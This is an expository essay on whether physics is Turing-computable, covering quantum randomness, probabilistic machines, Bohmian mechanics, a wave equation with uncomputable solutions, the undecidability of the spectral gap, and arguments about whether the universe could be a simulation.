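Each kind of radioactive atom has a *half-life*, the time within which an atom has an even chance of decaying. An atom's chance of decaying doesn't depend on its age, so one that has survived one half-life has an even chance of surviving another. If the half-life is one hour, the probability of surviving t hours is 2⁻ᵗ, which is ½ after one hour, ¼ after two and about 0.794 after twenty minutes. For a sample of four atoms, this gives the following probabilities.

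| Atoms left | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.211 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.422 | 0.335 |
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.316 | 0.586 |
| Average left | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

For example, each atom has a ¼ chance of surviving two hours. The probability that exactly one survives is 4 × ¼ × (¾)³, or about 0.422, because any of the four could be the survivor. The bottom row is the half-life curve. A Turing machine can calculate every number in the table to any precision from the time and the half-life, so the probabilities are Turing-computable even if the decays are unpredictable.

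### A record that no program prints

Suppose that every hour we take a fresh atom with a half-life of one hour, write 1 if it decays within the hour and 0 if it doesn't, and continue forever. The record is then like an endless series of fair coin tosses. For any finite part of the record, there is a program that prints it, since a program can contain a list of the digits. But with probability one, no program prints the whole record.

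To see why, we number all the programs that print endless series of 0s and 1s. The probability that our record matches the first program's series for 11 digits is 1/2¹¹, the probability that it matches the second program's series for 12 digits is 1/2¹², and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, so the probability that the record matches some program's series forever is at most 1/1,024. If we start with 21 digits instead of 11, this upper limit is less than one in a million. We can make it as small as we like by starting with more digits, so the probability that some program prints the record is zero.

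An outcome can have probability zero and still be possible. Every atom could decay within its hour, giving an endless record of 1s, and that record has the same probability as any other particular endless record.

### Three things "computable" can mean

When people say that the world is Turing-computable, they may mean any of three things.

| What a Turing machine can do | For the atom | If chance is irreducible |
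|---|---|---|
| Predict each event | Print the time of its decay | Impossible |
| Calculate the probabilities | Print 2⁻ᵗ for any time t | Possible |
| Produce typical histories, given random bits | Print decay times with the right statistics | Possible |

To produce a typical history, the machine has to turn fair random bits into events with probabilities other than one half. Suppose a simulated atom has a 0.794 probability of surviving twenty minutes. In binary, this number begins 0.11001. The machine compares random bits with these digits in order until it finds a difference. If the random bits are 1, 0, the second bit is smaller than the second digit, so the atom survives. If they are 1, 1, 1, the third bit is larger than the third digit, so the atom decays. The machine needs two bits on average.

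Irreducible chance rules out only the claim that a machine can predict each event. Copeland and Shagrir's bold thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, and whether chance refutes it depends on what counts as simulation. Braverman and colleagues' version of the physical Church–Turing thesis lets the machine use random bits when it needs them, so the atom is not a counterexample to it.

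### A machine that tosses coins

The machine that produces typical histories needs a supply of random bits, which logicians call a *random oracle*. Those bits almost certainly form a series that no program prints. But if the probability of getting a 1 is a computable number, such as ½, a machine that uses them to calculate things can calculate only what an ordinary machine can. De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved this in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956).

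The proof concerns machines that print lists of symbols. A symbol belongs to a machine's list if the machine will eventually print it with a probability greater than ½. In one of the paper's examples, a machine prints the symbol 0 as soon as a 0 comes up among its random bits. An ordinary machine can work out the list by trying every possible sequence of random bits. With one bit, the random machine prints its symbol in one case out of two, which isn't more than half. With two bits, it prints the symbol for 00, 01 and 10 but not for 11, a probability of ¾, so the ordinary machine adds the symbol to its own list.

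The same method works for functions. Suppose a coin-tossing machine gives the right value of a function more than half the time. An ordinary machine can simulate it on every possible series of one toss, then two, then three, and so on, until a single answer has more than half the probability. This may take far longer, but it computes the function.

In his slides *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, Phillips objects that this can't be right, because the tosses themselves are almost certainly non-computable. A machine could indeed copy out its tosses and so print a series that no program prints. But it would print a different series on every run, and each particular series has probability zero. The theorem is about whether a machine can reliably produce something we specify in advance, such as the halting function.

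The condition on the probability is essential. If a coin came up 1 with a probability whose binary digits recorded which Turing machines stop, we could learn the halting function by tossing it. One machine in the 1956 paper estimates the first digit of the probability from 100 tosses, the second from 10,000, the third from a million and so on. An atom's chance of decaying within an hour depends on its half-life, and nobody knows whether the half-life is a computable number. But finding the twelfth digit of that chance by this method would take 10²⁴ trials, more than the number of atoms in twelve grams of carbon, and we would have no reason to think that the digits recorded anything of interest.

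### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, stated the thesis in a way that allows for chance. He proposed that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every physical system that could be built or prepared. A simulation is perfect if no experiment could distinguish the machine from the system by the statistics of the results. A simulated atom therefore only has to have the same probability of decaying at each time as the real one, and the two may decay at different times.

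Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine doesn't meet this standard even in classical physics, because it can only approximate a system with a continuous range of states. He proved that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any quantum system that interacts with its surroundings, as every real system does, and has a finite number of independent states. He said it is an open question whether everything in nature is like this.

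A quantum computer can also generate random bits with any probability, including a non-computable one. A Turing machine with a source of fair random bits can only approximate a non-computable probability, though as closely as we like. But Deutsch showed that a quantum computer can compute exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine. It may be faster, but it can't compute the halting function.

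The general rules of quantum mechanics don't guarantee that probabilities are computable. They allow a law of motion that contains a non-computable number, which could make the probabilities non-computable too. Whether the atom's decay probabilities are computable depends on whether its half-life is.

### Quantum mechanics without chance

Quantum mechanics gives the probabilities of decay, but physicists disagree about whether chance is a basic feature of the world. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), a survey of devices that make random bits from quantum events, concludes that quantum randomness isn't merely ignorance, partly because of a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964. But Bell's theorem leaves a way out for anyone willing to give up something else. In *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020), Landsman explains that it rules out the combination of four claims:

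1. Hidden facts about a system determine the result of each measurement.
2. The probabilities of quantum mechanics are correct.
3. The choice of a measurement in one place doesn't affect the result of another far away.
4. Experimenters choose their measurements independently of the hidden facts.

In the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional view, there are no hidden facts and chance is real. David Bohm's theory includes hidden facts and distant influences. Gerard 't Hooft, who thinks the world is a cellular automaton, denies that experimenters' choices are independent. In Antony Valentini's version of Bohm's theory, the usual probabilities didn't always hold in the past.

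In the many-worlds interpretation, which Deutsch favours, a measurement has no single result, so chance isn't involved. The atom decays at different times in different branches of the world. A machine could in principle calculate how all the branches develop, but that wouldn't tell an observer when their own atom will decay.

In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, give the example of a particle that a magnet deflects up if it started in the top half of its wave and down if it started in the bottom half. A machine with precise starting positions could therefore predict the results, just as it could follow a chaotic system. But in Bohm's theory we can't find out the positions in advance more precisely than the quantum probabilities allow.

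Landsman (2022), in *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic*, argues that Bohm's theory still depends on chance. An endless record is *1-random* if, for every n, no program much shorter than n digits can print its first n digits. Quantum mechanics implies that an endless record of fair quantum tosses is 1-random with probability one. If Bohm's theory specified the positions in every run of the experiment, it would specify the whole record. But by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, we can compute only finitely many digits of a 1-random record. Landsman concludes that the positions must come from a random oracle outside the theory.

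Barrett and colleagues propose a law for Bohmian mechanics that needs no such oracle. It says that the particles' starting positions are *Martin-Löf random*, meaning that they pass every statistical test that a program could carry out. Their paper *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics* (2026) stresses that the results of any series of measurements that a program could specify then have the right frequencies with certainty, not just with probability one. The law has to be limited to such measurements because someone who knew all the positions could turn the magnet each time so that every particle went up.

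A theory can be deterministic without supplying its own starting conditions. Landsman accepts that Newton's physics doesn't supply them for the solar system, but he wants more from a deterministic theory of quantum experiments. His argument is more convincing as a point about computability. In the theory that Barrett and colleagues describe, nothing happens by chance, yet no program prints the record unless we give it the starting positions.

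### Can anyone prove that the record is non-computable?

The argument from counting programs shows only that the record is non-computable with probability one. Calude and Svozil make the stronger claim that certain quantum records can't be computable at all in *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness*. Abbott, Calude and colleagues developed their argument into a proof in *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2012).

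Abbott and colleagues consider a quantum system on which we can make certain sets of three yes-or-no measurements, exactly one of which always gives a yes. In 1967 Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that the results can't all be fixed in advance, if the result of a measurement doesn't depend on which others we make with it. Abbott and colleagues identified particular measurements whose results aren't fixed in advance. If we prepare the system so that one measurement is certain to give a yes, some others have an even chance of a yes according to quantum mechanics, and the results of these aren't fixed until we make them. Their random number generator relies on such measurements.

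They then assume, based on a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, that if a program could predict every result, the system must have had those results in advance. But the results did not exist in advance, so no program can print the endless record of them. By the same reasoning, no program can correctly give infinitely many of the record's digits, even if it skips the others.

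The proof doesn't apply to Bohm's theory, where the result of a measurement depends on what else we measure, or to the many-worlds interpretation, where measurements don't have single results. The proof also depends on the assumption about prediction. A fair coin could land 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, though with probability zero, even if nothing had determined the results. The assumption rules this out by treating any such pattern as proof that the results existed beforehand. Someone who believes in irreducible chance could reject the assumption and conclude only that the results are uncomputable with probability one.

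The result is also weaker than 1-randomness. *Comments on indeterminism and undecidability* (2021) points out that there can be rules connecting the digits of a record even if we can't determine any digit by itself. If we write down each result of a quantum toss twice, we can't predict any pair, but its second digit always equals its first, so a program about half as long as the record can print it.

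Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023), in *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, built a later version of the generator from a superconducting circuit that produces about 312,500 results a second. They describe the experiment as showing incomputability, but explain that no statistical test can decide whether a series is computable. Every finite record is computable, and changing finitely many digits of an infinite series doesn't affect whether it is computable. The standard tests for random number generators can't detect incomputability either, according to *Testing the 3D QRNG by Undoing* (2026). For example, the series 0123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, contains every block of digits as often as a random series would, but a very short program can print it. Experiments can therefore support the physical assumptions of the proof, but they can't directly confirm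 its conclusion.

### Noise can make the long run calculable

Although chance makes single events harder to predict, it can make long-run statistics easier to calculate. Without noise, some simple rules on an interval have long-run statistics that no program can calculate. *Ulam meets Turing* (2025) constructs examples among the quadratic rules, which include the logistic rule.

Suppose a marble carries out the calculation of a Turing machine as it moves around the left half of a box, and moves to the right half for good if the machine stops. The long-run proportion of time it spends on the right is 1 if the machine stops and 0 if it doesn't, so no program can calculate this proportion for every machine. Now suppose that random knocks send the marble from left to right with a probability of 1% at each step and back with a probability of 3%, and that it restarts the calculation whenever it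 returns. If the machine would need a million steps to stop, a knock will almost always interrupt it first. The marble then spends about a quarter of its time on the right, whether or not the machine would have stopped. Only short calculations change the proportion noticeably, and we can run those to see how they end.

Braverman and colleagues studied systems whose state stays within a bounded region and follows a computable rule, with a small random jump added at each step. They proved that, for almost every size of jump, a Turing machine can calculate the long-run statistics. If the jumps follow a bell curve and the rule is simple enough, it can do so efficiently. They conjecture that noise removes non-computability from every system that we can describe with a fixed number of quantities. An ordinary computer can run any program despite noise, but only if we keep adding memory, which adds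 quantities to the description.

They also suggest that a noisy system can calculate only as much as its memory allows, where memory means the number of states it can reliably keep apart. A bead on a one-metre wire that gets knocked by about a millimetre at every step has roughly a thousand distinguishable positions, or about ten bits of memory. If everything in nature is at least slightly noisy, we shouldn't expect to observe non-computable long-run statistics like those of the noiseless rules.

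### Programs on unreliable parts

Noise also affects which objects count as running programs. Chalmers's counterfactual condition requires a system to make each transition in a program's table whenever it is in the right state and receives the right input. Physical parts sometimes fail, so on a strict reading no laptop or brain runs any program.

A logic gate makes an error when noise pushes a voltage past the cut-off between 0 and 1. Suppose the voltage is 2.5 volts from the cut-off and the noise follows a bell curve with a typical size of half a volt. The voltage then crosses the cut-off about three times in ten million. If we halve the noise, it crosses less than once in 10²³. A chip with a billion gates, each working a billion times a second, would make hundreds of billions of errors a second in the noisier case and one every day and a half in the quieter one. Quantum devices can be far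 less reliable. Agüero Trejo and colleagues kept control errors in their circuit below 1%, but they read its three states correctly only 95%, 88% and 78% of the time.

Engineers can also build reliable machines from unreliable parts by using several copies of each part. Deutsch gives the probability that a job of N separate tasks fails when R processors attempt each task. If each processor fails with probability p and the machine can detect failures, that probability is 1 − (1 − pᴿ)ᴺ. With 1,000 tasks and p = 1%, the job is almost certain to fail with one processor per task, but it fails 9.5% of the time with two and about 0.1% of the time with three.

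If the machine can't detect failures, you can run three copies and take a majority vote. When each copy is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 votes. The part that counts the votes can fail too, a problem John von Neumann dealt with in a chapter of the same volume as the 1956 theorem.

We can adapt the counterfactual condition to such machines by requiring the right next state and output to follow with a probability of at least r, instead of always. The condition still covers every entry in the table, including those that a particular run doesn't use. The odd-or-even machine's faulty twin always goes wrong when it receives a 0 in state E, so it fails the condition even on a run where its trace is perfect. If r is 0.999, a machine that makes a random error once in 10,000 steps meets the condition, even on a run where an error spoils its trace. We would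 say that this machine runs the program and occasionally malfunctions. Putnam's rock still fails the condition, because his map covers only one run.

r must be above ½. A device that ignores its inputs and outputs 0 or 1 at random is right half the time as an AND gate, an OR gate or any other of the sixteen functions with two inputs, so it would implement all of them if r were ½. If r is above ½, it implements none of them, and no gate can implement two different functions under the same map, because two different outputs can't both have a probability above ½. A majority vote among copies can also make up for poor reliability, as long as each copy is right more than half the time. If each gate is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 101 gates is right about 98% of the time.

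But nothing in physics picks out one value of r above ½. A machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step will usually finish a ten-step calculation correctly, but it will complete 1,000 steps without error only 37% of the time. How reliable it has to be depends on how long the program runs and what we want it for. That is no problem for engineers, but it gives a functionalist about pain the same difficulty with a brain whose parts slowly become less reliable as with the length of a map.

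Another approach is to put the errors into the program. The mathematician John Conway, whom Phillips quotes, remarked that the theory of perfect machines can include unreliable ones if we add inputs "accessible only to gremlins". For example, we could give the odd-or-even machine an extra input that makes it go to the wrong state. The noisy machine then implements this larger automaton perfectly, as long as something physical, such as a stray voltage, supplies that input. If an error comes from irreducible quantum chance, nothing physical supplies it, and we need an automaton whose table gives the probability of each transition instead of a single next state.

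## A wave equation with no computable solution

A chaotic rule like Dowek's gives a computable orbit whenever its starting value is computable. The wave equation, which describes how sound spreads through still air, involves neither chaos nor chance. But in 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that starting data a program can calculate to any precision can lead to a wave that no program can calculate at a later time.

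### How the starting data hide the halting function

Suppose the air is at rest at time 0, and its pressure depends only on the distance r from a centre. Let q(r) be the amount by which the starting pressure exceeds normal pressure, in units in which sound travels a distance of 1 in a time of 1. To find the excess pressure at the centre at time t, we take the average of q over the sphere of radius t, multiply it by t, and calculate how fast this product changes with t. The average is just q(t), so the answer is

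q(t) + t × q′(t),

where q′ is the slope of q, or how steeply the pressure rises with distance. At time 1 the excess pressure at the centre is q(1) + q′(1), so it depends on a slope in the starting data.

A program can sometimes calculate a function to any precision without being able to calculate its slope. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) describes such a function, and a simplified version goes like this. We number all the Turing machines, run them side by side, and add a ripple to q whenever one of them stops. If the nth machine to stop is machine number j, the ripple is

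2⁻ʲ × sin(10ⁿ(r − 1)) / 10ⁿ.

At distance 1 this ripple has a slope of 2⁻ʲ, but it is never higher than 2⁻ʲ/10ⁿ. Suppose the first three machines to stop are numbers 3, 1 and 6, and machine 2 is the thousandth.

| Ripple | Machine that stopped | Slope it adds at distance 1 | Its greatest height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.015625 | 0.0000156 |
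| 1,000 | 2 | 0.25 | less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |

After three ripples we know the starting pressure everywhere to within a ten-thousandth, because all the later ripples together can't add more than that. But the slope, which is 0.640625 so far, will jump by a quarter if machine 2 ever stops, and we can't know in advance whether it will.

With all the ripples included, q(1) is 0, and the jth binary digit of the slope is 1 if machine j stops and 0 if it doesn't. This slope is the same number as the bead's uncomputable starting position under the doubling rule. Someone had to put the bead in the right place, but a program can calculate all the starting pressures for the wave, and the number then appears at the centre at time 1.

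The 2022 paper uses smoother ripples and confines them to a shell around the centre. It also proves that no program can recognise which starting data lead to a computable pressure at the centre. If we multiply all the ripples by a computable volume between 0 and 1, the pressure there is computable only when the volume is exactly 0. A program that reads the volume digit by digit can never confirm that it is 0, because a later digit might not be. Pour-El and Ning Zhong later found starting data for which the solution is nowhere computable.

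### What counts as the starting data

The problem doesn't arise for a string. If a long string starts at rest, its later height at a given point is the average of two starting heights, one on each side, so no slope is involved. The way we encode the data can still affect how long the calculation takes. According to *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026), a program can calculate some smooth starting velocities in polynomial time but not the later heights they produce, unless some counting problems are much easier than expected. If the program instead receives the data as a list of the pure tones that make up the wave, polynomial time is enough.

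In three dimensions, tiny changes in the starting pressure can have a large effect. A ripple a thousandth high can have a slope of 1,000, and so can a ripple a millionth high. However precisely we measure the pressures, the measurements put no limit on the pressure at the centre at time 1. This is worse than chaos, where more precise data let us follow the system for more steps. An equation is linear if the sum of two solutions is also a solution. Myrvold explains in *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* that Pour-El and Richards proved a general result about linear equations in 1983. Under mild conditions, such an equation always turns computable data into computable solutions if and only if small changes in the data make only small changes in the solution. Myrvold concludes that we can't test an uncomputable prediction of this kind, because experimenters can only set up the data approximately.

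Weihrauch and Zhong (2002), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, proved that a Turing machine can calculate the later wave if it receives approximations to the starting slopes as well as the starting heights. The calculation gives only the heights of the later wave, so the output has one less degree of smoothness than the input. They proved a similar result for Sobolev spaces, which measure the distance between two waves by averaging the differences in their heights and slopes.

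Energy is a natural measure for physicists, and it also depends on slopes. Ketland (2000), summarizing Pour-El and Richards's book, explains that computable data always lead to a computable wave if two waves count as close when their difference has little energy. Under this measure, the ripples are no longer computable starting data. The ripple for machine 2 would hardly change the pressure anywhere, but it would add a noticeable amount of energy, and we don't know whether it will ever come. An energy calculation doesn't determine the pressure at a single point, since a very narrow spike has little energy, but microphones don't measure that either.

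Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers three ways to use the wave to compute something that a Turing machine can't.

1. We could prepare the starting wave exactly. But this would mean meeting infinitely many conditions, and an experimenter can guarantee only finitely many.
2. We could prepare better and better approximations to its pressures. But the results at time 1 might never settle down.
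3. We could prepare better and better approximations to both its pressures and its slopes. The results would then settle down, but we can't calculate the slopes we need.

The equation also stops describing real air when the ripples become too narrow. If the unit of distance is a metre, the tenth ripple is already narrower than the average gap between air molecules. In *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (2018), Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak treat it as an open question whether the required data can occur physically.

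Quantum mechanics is better behaved in this respect, because states that start close together stay close together. Weihrauch reports Zhong's proof that the future state of a single particle is computable. Pratt (2008), on the same mailing list, cites a 1983 proof by John Baez that covers any number of particles interacting through electrical forces.

### A gap that depends on the halting function

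A material has a *spectral gap* if raising it from its lowest energy state to the next one takes some minimum amount of energy. Materials with a gap behave very differently at low temperatures from those without one. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no program can decide, for every material, whether it has a gap.

They consider atoms on a square grid, where neighbours interact by the same rule everywhere. For each whole number n, they construct a rule that gives the grid a gap of at least 1 if a universal Turing machine stops on input n. If the machine never stops, the grid is *gapless*, which means that a continuous range of energies begins right above the lowest one. A program that could always tell whether the grid has a gap would compute the halting function.

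The construction follows an idea of Richard Feynman's, in which a quantum system's lowest energy state contains a record of an entire computation. A never-repeating pattern of tiles divides the grid into squares of many sizes, and one edge of each square holds a record of the machine running on a tape of that length. Cubitt and colleagues add a small amount of energy to any record in which the machine stops. If the machine stops, every square large enough for the run adds this energy. The number of such squares increases with the area of the grid, so the total energy of the states that contain computations grows without limit. A separate state with no computation then has the lowest energy, 0, and every other state is at least 1 above it. If the machine never stops, the states that contain computations keep an energy of about 0 or less, and there is no gap.

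The theorem is about infinitely large grids, because "gapped" and "gapless" describe what happens as the grid grows forever. A finite grid has only finitely many energies, and a program can calculate all of them. This may take an extremely long time, since even a 10 by 10 grid of atoms with two states each requires a table of numbers with 2¹⁰⁰ rows. If the Turing machine encoded in the grid stops only after a very long run, the grid looks gapless until it is big enough to contain the run, and then a gap suddenly appears. No program can calculate how big the grid has to be for every n. Physicists often study small systems and extrapolate to large ones, and Cubitt and colleagues point out that no method of doing this can always work.

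The theorem also concerns an infinite family of grids. For any single grid, either a program that just prints "gapped" or one that just prints "gapless" gives the right answer, and physicists have proved whether many particular systems have a gap. But Cubitt and colleagues also show that, for any consistent list of axioms for mathematics that a program can write out, there are particular grids that the axioms can't prove to be either gapped or gapless.

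They admit that their models are highly artificial. Each atom needs an enormous number of states, and they didn't know whether the result would survive small changes to the interactions. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the theorem to chains of atoms, which the 2015 paper had left open. But *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reports that the undecidable behaviour of such chains is unstable. Since no real material matches a model exactly, this makes us less likely to see the behaviour in a laboratory.

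Like Moore's particle, the theorem counts only against Copeland and Shagrir's super-bold thesis about unbounded behaviour. It doesn't contradict their bold thesis, because a Turing machine can simulate every finite grid.

### Zuse's, Gandy's and Penrose's theses

Copeland and colleagues distinguish three claims about physics and computation. One is *Zuse's thesis*, that the universe is a digital computer. They object that every computation needs hardware that exists independently of it. John Conway first played his Game of Life, a cellular automaton, with plastic counters on a Go board, and those counters couldn't have been patterns in the game. If everything physical is a pattern in the universe's computation, nothing physical can be the hardware that runs it.

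Copeland and colleagues find all the available answers about the hardware unsatisfying. We could suppose that some unknown, non-physical hardware exists, but we would have no other reason to believe in it. Max Tegmark proposes that mathematical objects are the hardware, but mathematical objects don't change, and a computation has to go through steps. The physicist John Wheeler suggested that the basic yes-or-no facts depend on observers, but observers would themselves be patterns in the computation. We could also treat the thesis as a useful way to make predictions, or say that we can never know what the hardware is, but neither answer identifies it.

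*Gandy's thesis* is more modest. Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that a Turing machine can compute anything that a discrete, deterministic machine can compute, provided that machine's parts can't be arbitrarily small and its signals can't travel faster than light. He proved this for machines that meet four precise conditions. One is that each part's behavior depends only on its immediate surroundings.

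Copeland and colleagues think the proof does not cover one possible machine. General relativity allows spacetimes in which one computer runs forever while only an hour passes for a second computer, which can receive signals from any point in the first one's run. The second computer writes down 0 and instructs the first to simulate a Turing machine and send a signal if that machine halts. If a signal arrives, the second computer changes the 0 to 1. After an hour, it has the correct value of the halting function for that machine.

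Gandy's proof assumes that each state of a machine follows from the state just before it. In this example, the final 0 depends on there having been no signal at any of infinitely many steps, and there is no last step, so no state comes just before the 0. The machine is still deterministic in the ordinary sense, because chance plays no part. István Németi and others think people might one day build such a machine using a huge, slowly rotating black hole, while Aaronson, Piccinini and others see serious physical obstacles. Whether it would be computing is also disputed. It would be on Chalmers's account, but not if computing means following an algorithm step by step in the classical sense.

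The physicist Roger Penrose holds that what the brain does is not Turing-computable (*Penrose's thesis*). His argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a consistent list of axioms covers ordinary arithmetic and a program can write it out, some true statements about whole numbers don't follow from it. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding can't consist in following an algorithm that they could know to be reliable.

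Copeland and colleagues object that the argument proves too much. It also applies to a machine that can consult an oracle for the halting function, to a machine with an even stronger oracle, and so on. The argument implies that the mind isn't any physical system we could suggest, yet Penrose thinks that undiscovered physics explains the mind. The thesis could be true even if this argument for it fails. Turing suggested in a 1951 radio lecture that quantum mechanics might make it impossible for a computer to simulate the brain, but Copeland and colleagues know of no evidence that it does.

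| Thesis | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zuse's | The universe is a digital computer | Evidence that space or another quantity is continuous at every scale, or a process that no Turing machine can simulate |
| Gandy's | A discrete, deterministic machine can't compute more than a Turing machine | A working machine like the one with two computers |
| Penrose's | The brain does something that no Turing machine can calculate | An accurate simulation of a brain that uses only computable laws |

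Zuse's and Penrose's theses can't both be true, because a Turing machine can simulate any digital computer. Gandy's thesis is compatible with Penrose's, since the brain need not be a discrete machine. Experiments alone couldn't show that a process is uncomputable, for the same reason they couldn't show it for a record of quantum results. We would also need a well-tested theory that predicts the uncomputable behaviour.

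### An argument that the universe is not a simulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that we may be living in a computer simulation. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that this is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". Their argument comes to this:

1. A complete computational theory of physics would consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them.
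2. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in the theory's language don't follow from its axioms.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact state of a black hole.
4. The universe must therefore depend on something beyond the axioms and rules. They represent this by a *truth predicate*, which certifies true statements that no algorithm can list.
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave those facts out.
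6. So the universe isn't a simulation.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse what a theory can prove with what a process can do. Redden's example is the Game of Life, where a computer can find a cell's next state by looking only at that cell and its eight neighbours. Some patterns behave like universal Turing machines, so no program can tell for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. But the computer doesn't need to know whether a pattern will settle down to calculate its next step.

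For any list of axioms that Gödel's theorem applies to, there is a Turing machine that never stops, although the axioms don't prove that it never stops. A universal Turing machine can still simulate it step by step for as long as we like. So the existence of unprovable truths doesn't imply that the world's evolution cannot be computed.

Faizal and colleagues also don't show that any unprovable statement describes the state of a black hole. Gödel's theorem gives them true but unprovable statements about whole numbers. In a world like the Game of Life, the unprovable truths are about what never happens. Anything that does happen to a finite pattern within a finite time is provable, because we can write out every step that leads to it.

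They also misstate a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, saying that every statement above a certain Kolmogorov complexity is undecidable. But if N is a random number with a million digits, the statement "N = N" is about as complex as N and is trivial to prove. Chaitin's theorem is about statements that a particular number's complexity exceeds some bound.

As evidence for the truth predicate, they cite undecidable problems in physics, including the spectral gap of an infinite grid. But nobody has observed such a grid, and a Turing machine can calculate the energies of any finite one. They also rely on Penrose's argument that human understanding goes beyond algorithms, which faces the objection about oracles. By definition, no algorithm can list the statements that satisfy the truth predicate, so the claim that the universe depends on it already assumes that the universe isn't computable.

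Redden says that to rule out a simulation, one would have to show that the universe must solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. Pour-El and Richards's wave comes closer to this than the spectral gap does, because its uncomputable value occurs at a particular place and time. But the wave requires infinitely fine ripples, and a simulation that left out the ripples too fine to exist in real air would lose nothing we could observe. Even an uncomputable process in nature would rule out only simulations on computers like ours. If machines in the simulators' universe could solve the halting problem, their simulation wouldn't have to be an algorithm in Turing's sense.
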